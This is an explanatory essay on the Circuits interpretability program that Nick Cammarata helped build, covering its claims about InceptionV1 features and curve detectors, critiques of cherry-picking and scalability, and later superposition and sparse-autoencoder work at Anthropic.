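# Criticism and legacy of the Circuits program that Nick Cammarata helped build

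## What did the Circuits program claim, and what did it show?

The Circuits program was an OpenAI research effort to reverse-engineer an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. The team published its results in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021 as a series of short illustrated articles. Chris Olah began the work in 2018. Nick Cammarata joined later and did much of the detailed study of individual neurons and their connections.

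The Circuits program belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most work in the field looked for a simple account of a whole network's behavior, while the Circuits team studied what each small part computes. Researchers now call this approach mechanistic interpretability, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes Circuits as its original project.

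Researchers still disagree about how much the Circuits program established. Critics have asked whether the published examples were typical, whether its slow manual work could cover a large model, and what to do about neurons with several unrelated meanings. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread some of its best-known evidence.

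### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation that runs through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces a single number, its activation. To get that number, multiply the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by a weight, add up the products and a constant, and replace a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

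Here a₁ to aₙ are the previous layer's activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the constant. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs match the labels on its training examples.

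An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each category. A convolutional classifier applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a detector that responds to an edge in one corner has copies that respond to the same edge elsewhere. The Circuits team used "neuron" to mean a detector together with all its copies. They studied InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to consider going through them all. Its layers have names such as mixed3b, and "3b:379" means unit 379 in that layer.

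*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined the program's terms. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of that layer's neurons, often just a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. It can contain fewer than a dozen features or a great many.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the team relied heavily on feature visualization, which produces an image that makes a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the procedure. It starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but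 doesn't look like a photograph, so researchers jitter, rotate or rescale the image slightly at each step. Everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the activation, so the image shows what causes the neuron to fire. Collecting photographs that excite the neuron is less informative, because they also contain many things that may have nothing to do with the response.

The same 2017 article contains the neuron that later caused the most argument, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55. When the researchers asked for several visualizations that differed from one another, they got cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later listed its triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, and denied that any common factor explained the mixture. The optimized images showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". (Cammarata has since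 changed his mind: according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now attributes the response to a V shape common to cats and cars.)

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, were a serious obstacle for the program because its method depends on giving each neuron a meaning and then interpreting the weights between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The team proposed superposition as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

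### The three claims

*Zoom In* opened the series with three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand in the same way. The third, which the team called universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues labeled all three "speculative". They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about biological cells in 1839 and was badly wrong about how cells form. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

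The claim about features was more contentious in 2020 than it may sound now. Some researchers argued that image networks respond mainly to texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. The team responded with examples from several layers of the network. A neuron that detects dog heads in any pose was roughly what supporters of the claim would have expected. But high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth region on the other, baffled the team at first. In retrospect, they make sense as a cue for the boundary between an object and an out-of-focus background.

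In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah wrote that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. The claim that features are typically understandable therefore rested mostly on those layers. Olah also said bluntly that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

The most elaborate early example of a circuit was a four-layer pathway for detecting dog heads. Separate neurons handle heads facing left and heads facing right, each side inhibits the other, and a later layer combines them into neurons that respond to both. Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a detector for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The team argued that such accounts are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. Olah reported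 one edit that tests this, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right.

Another circuit was harder to reconcile with the program's claims. A car neuron in layer mixed4c responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature appeared to be spread across several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. The team introduced the word "superposition" to describe this.

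The evidence for universality was thin, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known convolutional networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and some of the same low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They wrote that a proper test would first establish that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same weights form between those features.

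Later work has strengthened the part of the claim that concerns features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network whose main layers are not convolutions. Each detector responds to a specific angle, and together they span the range of angles. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 vision models and finds that they share a set of interpretable dimensions. Because individual neurons have no fixed counterparts across models, those dimensions come from factoring data on how similar each model's representations of different objects are. This supports shared features in a looser sense than a "periodic table" of neurons, the team's most hopeful version of universality. It does little to strengthen or weaken the claim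 about circuits.

### The curve detectors

The team did its most careful work on ten neurons in layer mixed3b that fire for curves, each at its own preferred orientation. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces, so the team chose curves, which were only slightly more disputed than edges. Curves are also easy to draw to specification, and the layer is shallow enough to trace every connection back to the pixels.

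Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

- Feature visualization: images optimized to excite the neurons reliably contain curves.
- Dataset examples: the ImageNet images that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flawed or tilted ones.
- Synthetic examples: artificial curves excite a neuron only when they lie close to its preferred orientation, and straight lines or sharp corners produce little response.
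- Joint tuning: as an image rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the next in the family begins.
- Feature implementation: the weights leading into the neurons amount to a readable algorithm for detecting curves.
- Feature use: the later neurons that depend on them detect things with curves in them, such as circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.
- Handwritten circuits: weights that a person sets from scratch, following this understanding, produce similar detectors.

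Most of the detailed measurements concern one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at top examples might call it a clock detector. The team could check this because a neuron's value, before negatives are set to zero, is a sum of earlier neurons' activations, each multiplied by a weight. This let them calculate exactly how much each earlier neuron contributed. They visualized these contributions and saw curves.

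Cammarata also labeled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and "opposing" curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and images that made the neuron fire strongly almost always contained a curve.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurs, and most of the images labeled as curves fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The team left out a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, because they expected labeling errors to dominate it. They instead used contribution to expected value, which multiplies each activation by its probability to measure how much of the neuron's average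 output comes from each kind of image. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output.

That leaves 45% from images in which Cammarata saw no matching curve. The team attributed this to labeling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. There is some evidence of labeling errors. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages, and visualizations of each earlier neuron's contribution revealed faint curves he had missed. But this uses the neuron to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. On its own, 55% would be a fairly weak result.

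Synthetic images avoid the labeling problem and provide much stronger evidence. The team rendered curves with chosen radii and orientations, and the most effective ones activated curve detectors such as 3b:379 up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Changing the color or brightness had little effect. Angles activated the neurons less than arcs did, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner into a curve. The detectors were also somewhat fragile, since barely visible changes in a curve could shift their activation by several standard deviations. The team also found a mild preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve, and offered several explanations without favoring one.

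The family of curve neurons does not cover the full circle of orientations as neatly as *Zoom In* suggested. The closer study found two large gaps between preferred orientations and some smaller ones, which are partly filled by "double curve" neurons that each respond to two orientations. In 2024, Gorton studied the same layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Some of its features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps, where no single neuron responds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the autoencoder's features as fragments of one continuous feature for a curve's orientation. Neither result casts doubt on whether these neurons respond to curves, but both suggest that cataloging neurons missed some features, even in the program's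 best example.

### Building a curve from weights

The network builds its curve detectors in a few stages. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these into detectors for lines and small curves, which the layer mixed3b combines into the full curve detectors.

A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full detector with the same orientation, with one weight for each relative position. The large positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, and the weights around the arc are small or negative. The full detector therefore gets the most excitation when the early one responds to a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response.

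The pattern of weights rotates to match each detector's orientation, a symmetry the team called equivariance. Someone who understands the wiring of one curve detector therefore more or less understands the wiring of all ten, and similar symmetries among the line and edge detectors beneath them reduce the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

This account omits many smaller weights that feed into the curve detectors, and the team did not know what those weights do. The grids also simplify the network, because each one multiplies two successive steps and ignores the operation between them that turns negative values into zero.

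The handwritten circuit tested whether the account was good enough. According to Olah, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. The result had around 50,000 parameters, set without consulting the original ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on synthetic curves, the artificial neurons approximate those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

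The handmade detectors are probably the program's most impressive single result, since it is hard to see how a badly mistaken theory of the weights could have produced detectors that worked. However, they were not as robust to colors and textures as the originals. The team had understood an algorithm that is sufficient for the core of the behavior, and some of the unexplained smaller weights may well account for the rest.

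### Cammarata's part

The *Distill* articles list who did what in unusual detail. Olah wrote most of the text of *Zoom In*, and Cammarata was closely involved in framing and revising it. Olah also made the first attempts to explain neurons through their weights, which Gabriel Goh extended. Olah and colleagues credit Cammarata with characterizing much larger and deeper circuits, greatly increasing the number of neurons the team could explain from their weights, and carrying out the detailed, months-long study of the curve detectors. He also made the connection to systems biology, where researchers look for recurring patterns in networks of genes and cells. Olah created the handmade curve network, and Cammarata expanded it for publication.

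In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues applied the Circuits approach to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They found neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. In the same model, Cammarata noticed that a neuron's negative values are often interpretable too.

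## Were the examples cherry-picked, and could manual analysis scale?

The Circuits team chose which examples to present, including the dog-head and car circuits and the curve detectors, which are ten neurons out of about 10,000. Critics have asked whether such examples are typical, whether researchers could study the remaining neurons as carefully, and whether larger networks would be any easier to understand.

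### Were the examples typical?

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt, two researchers at Facebook AI Research, argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples. They cited the work of Olah's group as one of many cases. In their view, researchers tended to assume without checking that a method shows something real about the network and that the example on the page is typical. An appealing picture makes both mistakes easier because it gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Morcos and Leavitt compared visualizations to a Rorschach test and warned that researchers who judge them by eye can cherry-pick without meaning to.

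Some of their evidence concerns class selectivity, meaning how much a neuron's response varies between categories of image. Morcos had found that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. He and Leavitt then penalized selectivity during training and found that networks mostly still worked without it. This evidence against Circuits is weaker than it may look, because a curve detector fires for clocks, cups and wheels, so it can detect curves well despite low class selectivity.

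Their advice on hypotheses is a bigger problem for the program. They rated the statement that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function as very weak, because nobody can say what would count against it. The first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, is close to this. Their strong version predicts that switching off curve neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that switching off more selective ones will reduce it more. It also includes a rival prediction, that removing a direction spread over many neurons will do more damage. The team's seven arguments about curve detectors show what the neurons detect and which later neurons use them, but none measures how much the network's answers depend on those neurons.

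Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the charge of cherry-picking more directly in 2023. He compared the clear images at the top of the 2017 feature visualization article with images from OpenAI's public catalog for units deep in a related network, Inception-v4. The second set was much harder to describe and, in his experience, more typical. He also pointed out that a large network contains so many small subnetworks that someone who looks through enough of them will find a few that seem to have a sensible explanation. Olah and colleagues presented selected circuits without correcting for how many they might have considered. Casper thought the curve study left little room for plausible doubt, but he objected that curve detection is a very simple task. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) repeated the complaint about images, writing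 that visualizations that aren't cherry-picked are "often abstract and strange-looking".

Strange-looking images can still be informative, however. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 itself in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed people images that excite a unit very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. When the reference images were feature visualizations, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better on units hand-picked for being interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

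That comparison used only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if only the showcased neurons made sense, people should have done far worse on the random ones, and they didn't. The comparison is probably the best single answer to the cherry-picking charge, at least for a neuron's strongest responses.

The same experiment also undermined the argument by Olah's group that optimized images isolate what causes a neuron to fire, because people scored 92% when the reference images were ordinary photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument on crowdworkers and experts and found no evidence that optimized images gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did. The damage to Circuits is limited, since the team also routinely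 used photographs.

### Why the strongest responses can mislead

Looking only at the input that excites a neuron most can be misleading, even when the neuron is typical. Morcos and Leavitt borrowed an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to random static, and fires more strongly the more probable an image is as static. If each pixel varies around gray, the most probable image is a plain gray square, because gray is the most likely value for every pixel. Real static almost never looks like that, so a search for the input that excites the neuron most would return an image quite unlike anything that makes it fire in practice.

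Photographs and sentences from a dataset have a different weakness, because the ones that most activate a neuron depend on the dataset as well as on the neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron shared a compelling pattern. When the researchers switched to another dataset, the pattern vanished and different kinds of sentences activated the neuron most.

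The curve team guarded against cherry-picking by sampling images at every level of activation for 3b:379, including negative values. As the activation fell, clean curves gave way to flawed ones, then mostly to straight lines or images with no arc, and finally to curves facing the wrong way. This progression is what one would expect from a neuron with a single meaning. For the hand-labeling, the team drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation so that the common weak responses didn't crowd out the rare strong ones. The team also generated deliberately varied feature visualizations and still got curves, whereas the same method had shown that 4e:55 responds to a mixture of things.

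These checks are good, but the team ran the most laborious ones on one neuron, so we learn little from them about how often a less careful reading of another neuron would pass.

### Can a circuit fail a test?

Olah and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that their work was too qualitative. In *Zoom In*, they proposed treating interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers make empirical claims about a network and try to refute them, for instance by editing a circuit's weights. If the circuit is small enough, researchers can predict the effect of an edit by mathematical reasoning. Olah and colleagues accepted that this rigor requires narrower claims, since a claim about a circuit covers much less than a claim about the whole model.

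So circuits are falsifiable, and Olah's edit to the dog-head pathway tested a prediction that could have failed. But other explanations might pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, a Boolean (true-or-false) function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

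They first enumerated every subnetwork and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", and accept either. For each algorithm, they looked for ways to assign the intermediate steps to neurons. They tested each assignment by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking that the output changed as it would under that algorithm. They found 159 assignments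 that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm, so correctly predicting the effect of an intervention was not enough to establish which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not reliably narrow these to one.

It is unclear how far this applies to InceptionV1. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, although the decline leveled off after four gates, and InceptionV1 has to distinguish a thousand categories. The Circuits team also did more than look for any subnetwork that reproduces an output. A rival account of the curve detectors would have to fit their responses to artificial curves, the weights leading into them, and the later neurons that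 use them, which is much harder to do by accident. Still, the XOR results are a good reason not to treat the handwritten circuit as proof that InceptionV1 does nothing else.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic response that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions may differ on untested inputs, though, and those inputs would matter most to someone relying on a circuit for safety.

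### The cost in labor

The team first estimated that understanding the curve family would take a week. It took months, and they came to think that a complete investigation would fill a book. They conceded that this might seem worrying to anyone hoping to reverse-engineer a whole network, but said that most of the effort was optional. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and found that they could usually do the same for other families. OpenAI's catalog could show a neuron's visualizations and the photographs that activated it most within seconds.

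A rough calculation shows how much depends on this reply. If "months" means three months, all 10,000 neurons fall into families of ten, and each family takes as long as the curves did, a team of the same size would need 3,000 months, or 250 years, to study all 1,000 families. At the original estimate of one week per family, the team would need about 19 years. If a first look takes ten minutes per neuron, one person could cover the whole network in about 1,700 hours, less than a year of full-time work.

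The assumptions behind the 250-year estimate are probably wrong in both directions. The team spent part of those months inventing techniques that later studies could reuse, so later work could go faster. But curves are simple features in a shallow layer, and many deeper neurons could take longer because they are polysemantic or belong to no neat family. The gap between 250 years and one year mostly reflects different standards of evidence. The team's best answer to the charge of cherry-picking relies on months of checks, while its answer on labor assumes that a glance is enough. A glance at the top photographs for 3b:379 could wrongly suggest that it detects clocks.

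The problem gets worse with larger models. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers needed months of intensive work to find the components involved in one task, and those components performed less well when the task's format changed slightly. Casper concluded that, within mechanistic interpretability, AI safety researchers should prioritize only work on automating the search for explanations.

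*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) was the first large attempt to automate the analysis. It began with Cammarata's idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and the OpenAI team applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 first wrote a short explanation of a neuron from examples of text and the neuron's activations. Then, given only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment in other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

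Most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the average score as 0.15 and describes GPT-4's explanations as often too broad. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's but still low, which may be because many of the neurons have no accurate one-sentence description.

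The method also doesn't describe circuits. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods and might help predict a capital letter or count sentences. The explanation "fires on periods" would score equally well in either case.

Even the high scores were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used newly generated sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. Neurons fired 64% of the time when a sentence contained something their explanation covered, and the explanations covered the text only 50% of the time when the neurons fired. They also swapped neurons' activations between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations suggested.

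An explanation can be wrong and still score well. Suppose a neuron fires on "2000" but not "2001", and GPT-4 describes it as firing on both. OpenAI's scoring used five passages that strongly excited the neuron and five random ones. Because "2001" is rare in ordinary text, it would almost never appear in those passages, and the mistake would go unnoticed. Automation had made explanations much easier to produce, but OpenAI repeated the old mistake of testing them mainly on a neuron's strongest responses. Agent-run neuron studies followed in 2026.

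### Would larger models be easier to read?

There was some reason to hope that scale would help. A larger network has more neurons, so it might not need to pack several features into each one. Models trained on more data also tend to decide more like people do, perhaps because they rely on features that people recognize.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this hope with a larger version of the Borowski experiment. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For the main comparison, they randomly selected 84 units from each model and had 30 people judge each one. Across all their experiments, they collected over 130,000 responses from more than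 1,900 people.

People scored around 80% for every model when they had photographs as references. Most of the differences between models were not significant, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With feature visualizations, scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate at classification. For most models, scores differed little between units in early and late layers, which is mildly encouraging for Circuits because the team had covered the early layers best.

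The 80% figure comes from the easiest form of the task, in which one of the two new photographs is among those in the dataset that activate the unit most strongly. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activations, and scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance. People could recognize the images that activated a unit most strongly but had a poor grasp of its behavior more generally. This result is more worrying for the study of individual neurons than the lack of improvement with scale is.

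The comparison between models also has problems. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the test for two of the models, replacing the strongly exciting reference images with middling ones that should have been almost useless. People still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because they could work out the answer from what the unit did not respond to. The original scores put the ResNet ahead, 83% to 80%, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order. Small differences in the 2023 ranking are therefore very weak evidence that one model is more interpretable than another.

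Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers, then asked people to click where a feature would fire in a new image or to describe it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary classifier scored 86. Four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and about 80. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score, much as Morcos and Leavitt would have predicted.

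Neither test shows that size itself makes a model harder to read. In the 2026 study, the larger of two ordinary classifiers outscored the smaller one on the clicking task, 86 to 80.3. Using automated measures, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and weaker convolutional networks were usually less interpretable, as were vision transformers. The evidence so far suggests that how a model is trained matters more than its size, and that researchers can't count on models becoming easier to read as they improve. However, these are all vision models, and the largest in the 2023 comparison is a tiny fraction of Chinchilla's size.

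Even if individual units are about as hard to read in larger models, the total work grows with the number of units. On the assumptions that gave 250 years for InceptionV1, interpreting the neurons of GPT-2 XL would take nearly 7,700 years. Checking explanations is cheaper than producing them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their human test on all of GoogLeNet's units, which they put at roughly 7,000, would cost around $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then developed an automated measure that correlates well with human scores. It can identify which units people would find readable, but someone still has to work out what those units do.

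Hendrycks and Hiscott think the project is misguided for a more basic reason. A modern model's weights can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could explain its behavior briefly enough for a person to hold in mind. Any such summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But Olah and colleagues never promised a short summary. They hoped to break claims about a model's behavior into many claims about circuits, and people could search a long catalog of circuits without memorizing it. The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer, because even the curve study left many small weights unexplained.

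## How did Anthropic's work respond to polysemantic neurons?

More labor would not have solved the problem of polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that researchers can't separate. Suppose a neuron that responds to both cats and cars strongly excites a later neuron. The link may help the network recognize cats, while other weights cancel its unwanted effect on cars, or the reverse may be true, and the weight would be the same either way.

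Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might either "unfold" a trained network, turning each polysemantic neuron into several pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons. Researchers have since tried both.

### The car circuit

The first evidence that unfolding might work came from the InceptionV1 circuit that spreads a car detector's signal over dog detectors. Olah and colleagues found this striking because the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so the mixture was not a failure to tell them apart. They suggested that mixing the signals saves neurons, and that a later layer can recover the right one from the pattern of activity across the group as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This was a plausible explanation of one circuit, but they did not measure how well later layers recover either signal.

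Olah continued the research at Anthropic in a series of papers called the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he wrote that the team was focused on resolving superposition. The researchers still looked for features and used the network's weights to work out the circuits connecting them. But they now studied transformers, the networks behind modern language models, where neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare. They therefore needed to find meaningful directions without relying on individual neurons. *Zoom In* had already defined features as directions, so this changed the team's practice more than its theory.

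### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first asked whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions at all. Their model takes a list of feature values, x, and compresses it into a shorter list by multiplying it by a matrix W. It then tries to recover the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of numbers called biases, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the output match x, and errors on important features count for more. The features are artificial. Each is zero with some fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

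Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping as many features as it has dimensions and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the model stores only the two most important features when all five are usually active. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

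Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, and every direction has length 1. Each feature's raw output is then the cosine of the angle between its direction and feature 1's. The correct output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, so any nonzero output for another feature is interference.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Raw output | With longer directions | After bias of −0.45 | After ReLU |
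| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | −1.17 | −1.62 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −1.17 | −1.62 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference at features 3 and 4. A bias of −0.31 would remove the positive interference at features 2 and 5, but it would also lower the correct output to 0.69. Making every direction about 20% longer and using a bias of −0.45 fixes both problems. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models make the same two kinds of adjustment.

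The trick fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both 1, the same weights and biases give zero for both of them and 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent. If features are active independently of each other, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs when each is active 10% of the time, and on 81% when each is active half the time. This is why superposition needs sparse features.

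An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones.

Their experiment shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence that superposition explains any particular neuron in a real network, because the researchers chose the features, made them sparse, and supplied more of them than the model had dimensions. They said it was "very unclear" what would generalize.

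### Replacing neurons with a learned list

The Anthropic team first tried to train language models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the neurons were still polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time.

They explain why with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's next word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic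 neuron, so a neuron with unrelated meanings, such as 4e:55, does not by itself establish superposition.

The team then turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the original model alone and look for features in its activations afterwards. For a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, the method worked as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activations. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion lists of 512 numbers.
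2. Pass each list through an encoder, which multiplies it by a matrix, adds biases and applies a ReLU. In the version they studied most closely, this produced 4,096 feature activations.
3. Pass those through a decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the original 512 numbers.
4. Train the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total feature activation. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input.
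5. Read the text that activates each feature and work out what it means.

Normally nobody could recover 4,096 unknown values from 512 numbers, because many answers would fit. Assuming that only a few features are active narrows the possibilities, as in the pentagon example.

One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder's features were often much more specific, such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature was interpretable, but they found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder had worked. They also took no position on whether the model is really made of these features or the features are just a convenient description.

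Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They studied the middle of its residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

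The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature fires on many kinds of programming error. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model predict what faulty code would have produced without the bug. These experiments test whether a feature affects the output, and the seven arguments for curve detectors did not include such a test. But ten times the normal maximum is an extreme setting, so the bridge experiment provides less evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

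Templeton and colleagues also guarded against cherry-picking by comparing 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Another Claude model wrote explanations and used them to predict activations, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. The autoencoder had also done more than rediscover neurons, since for 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

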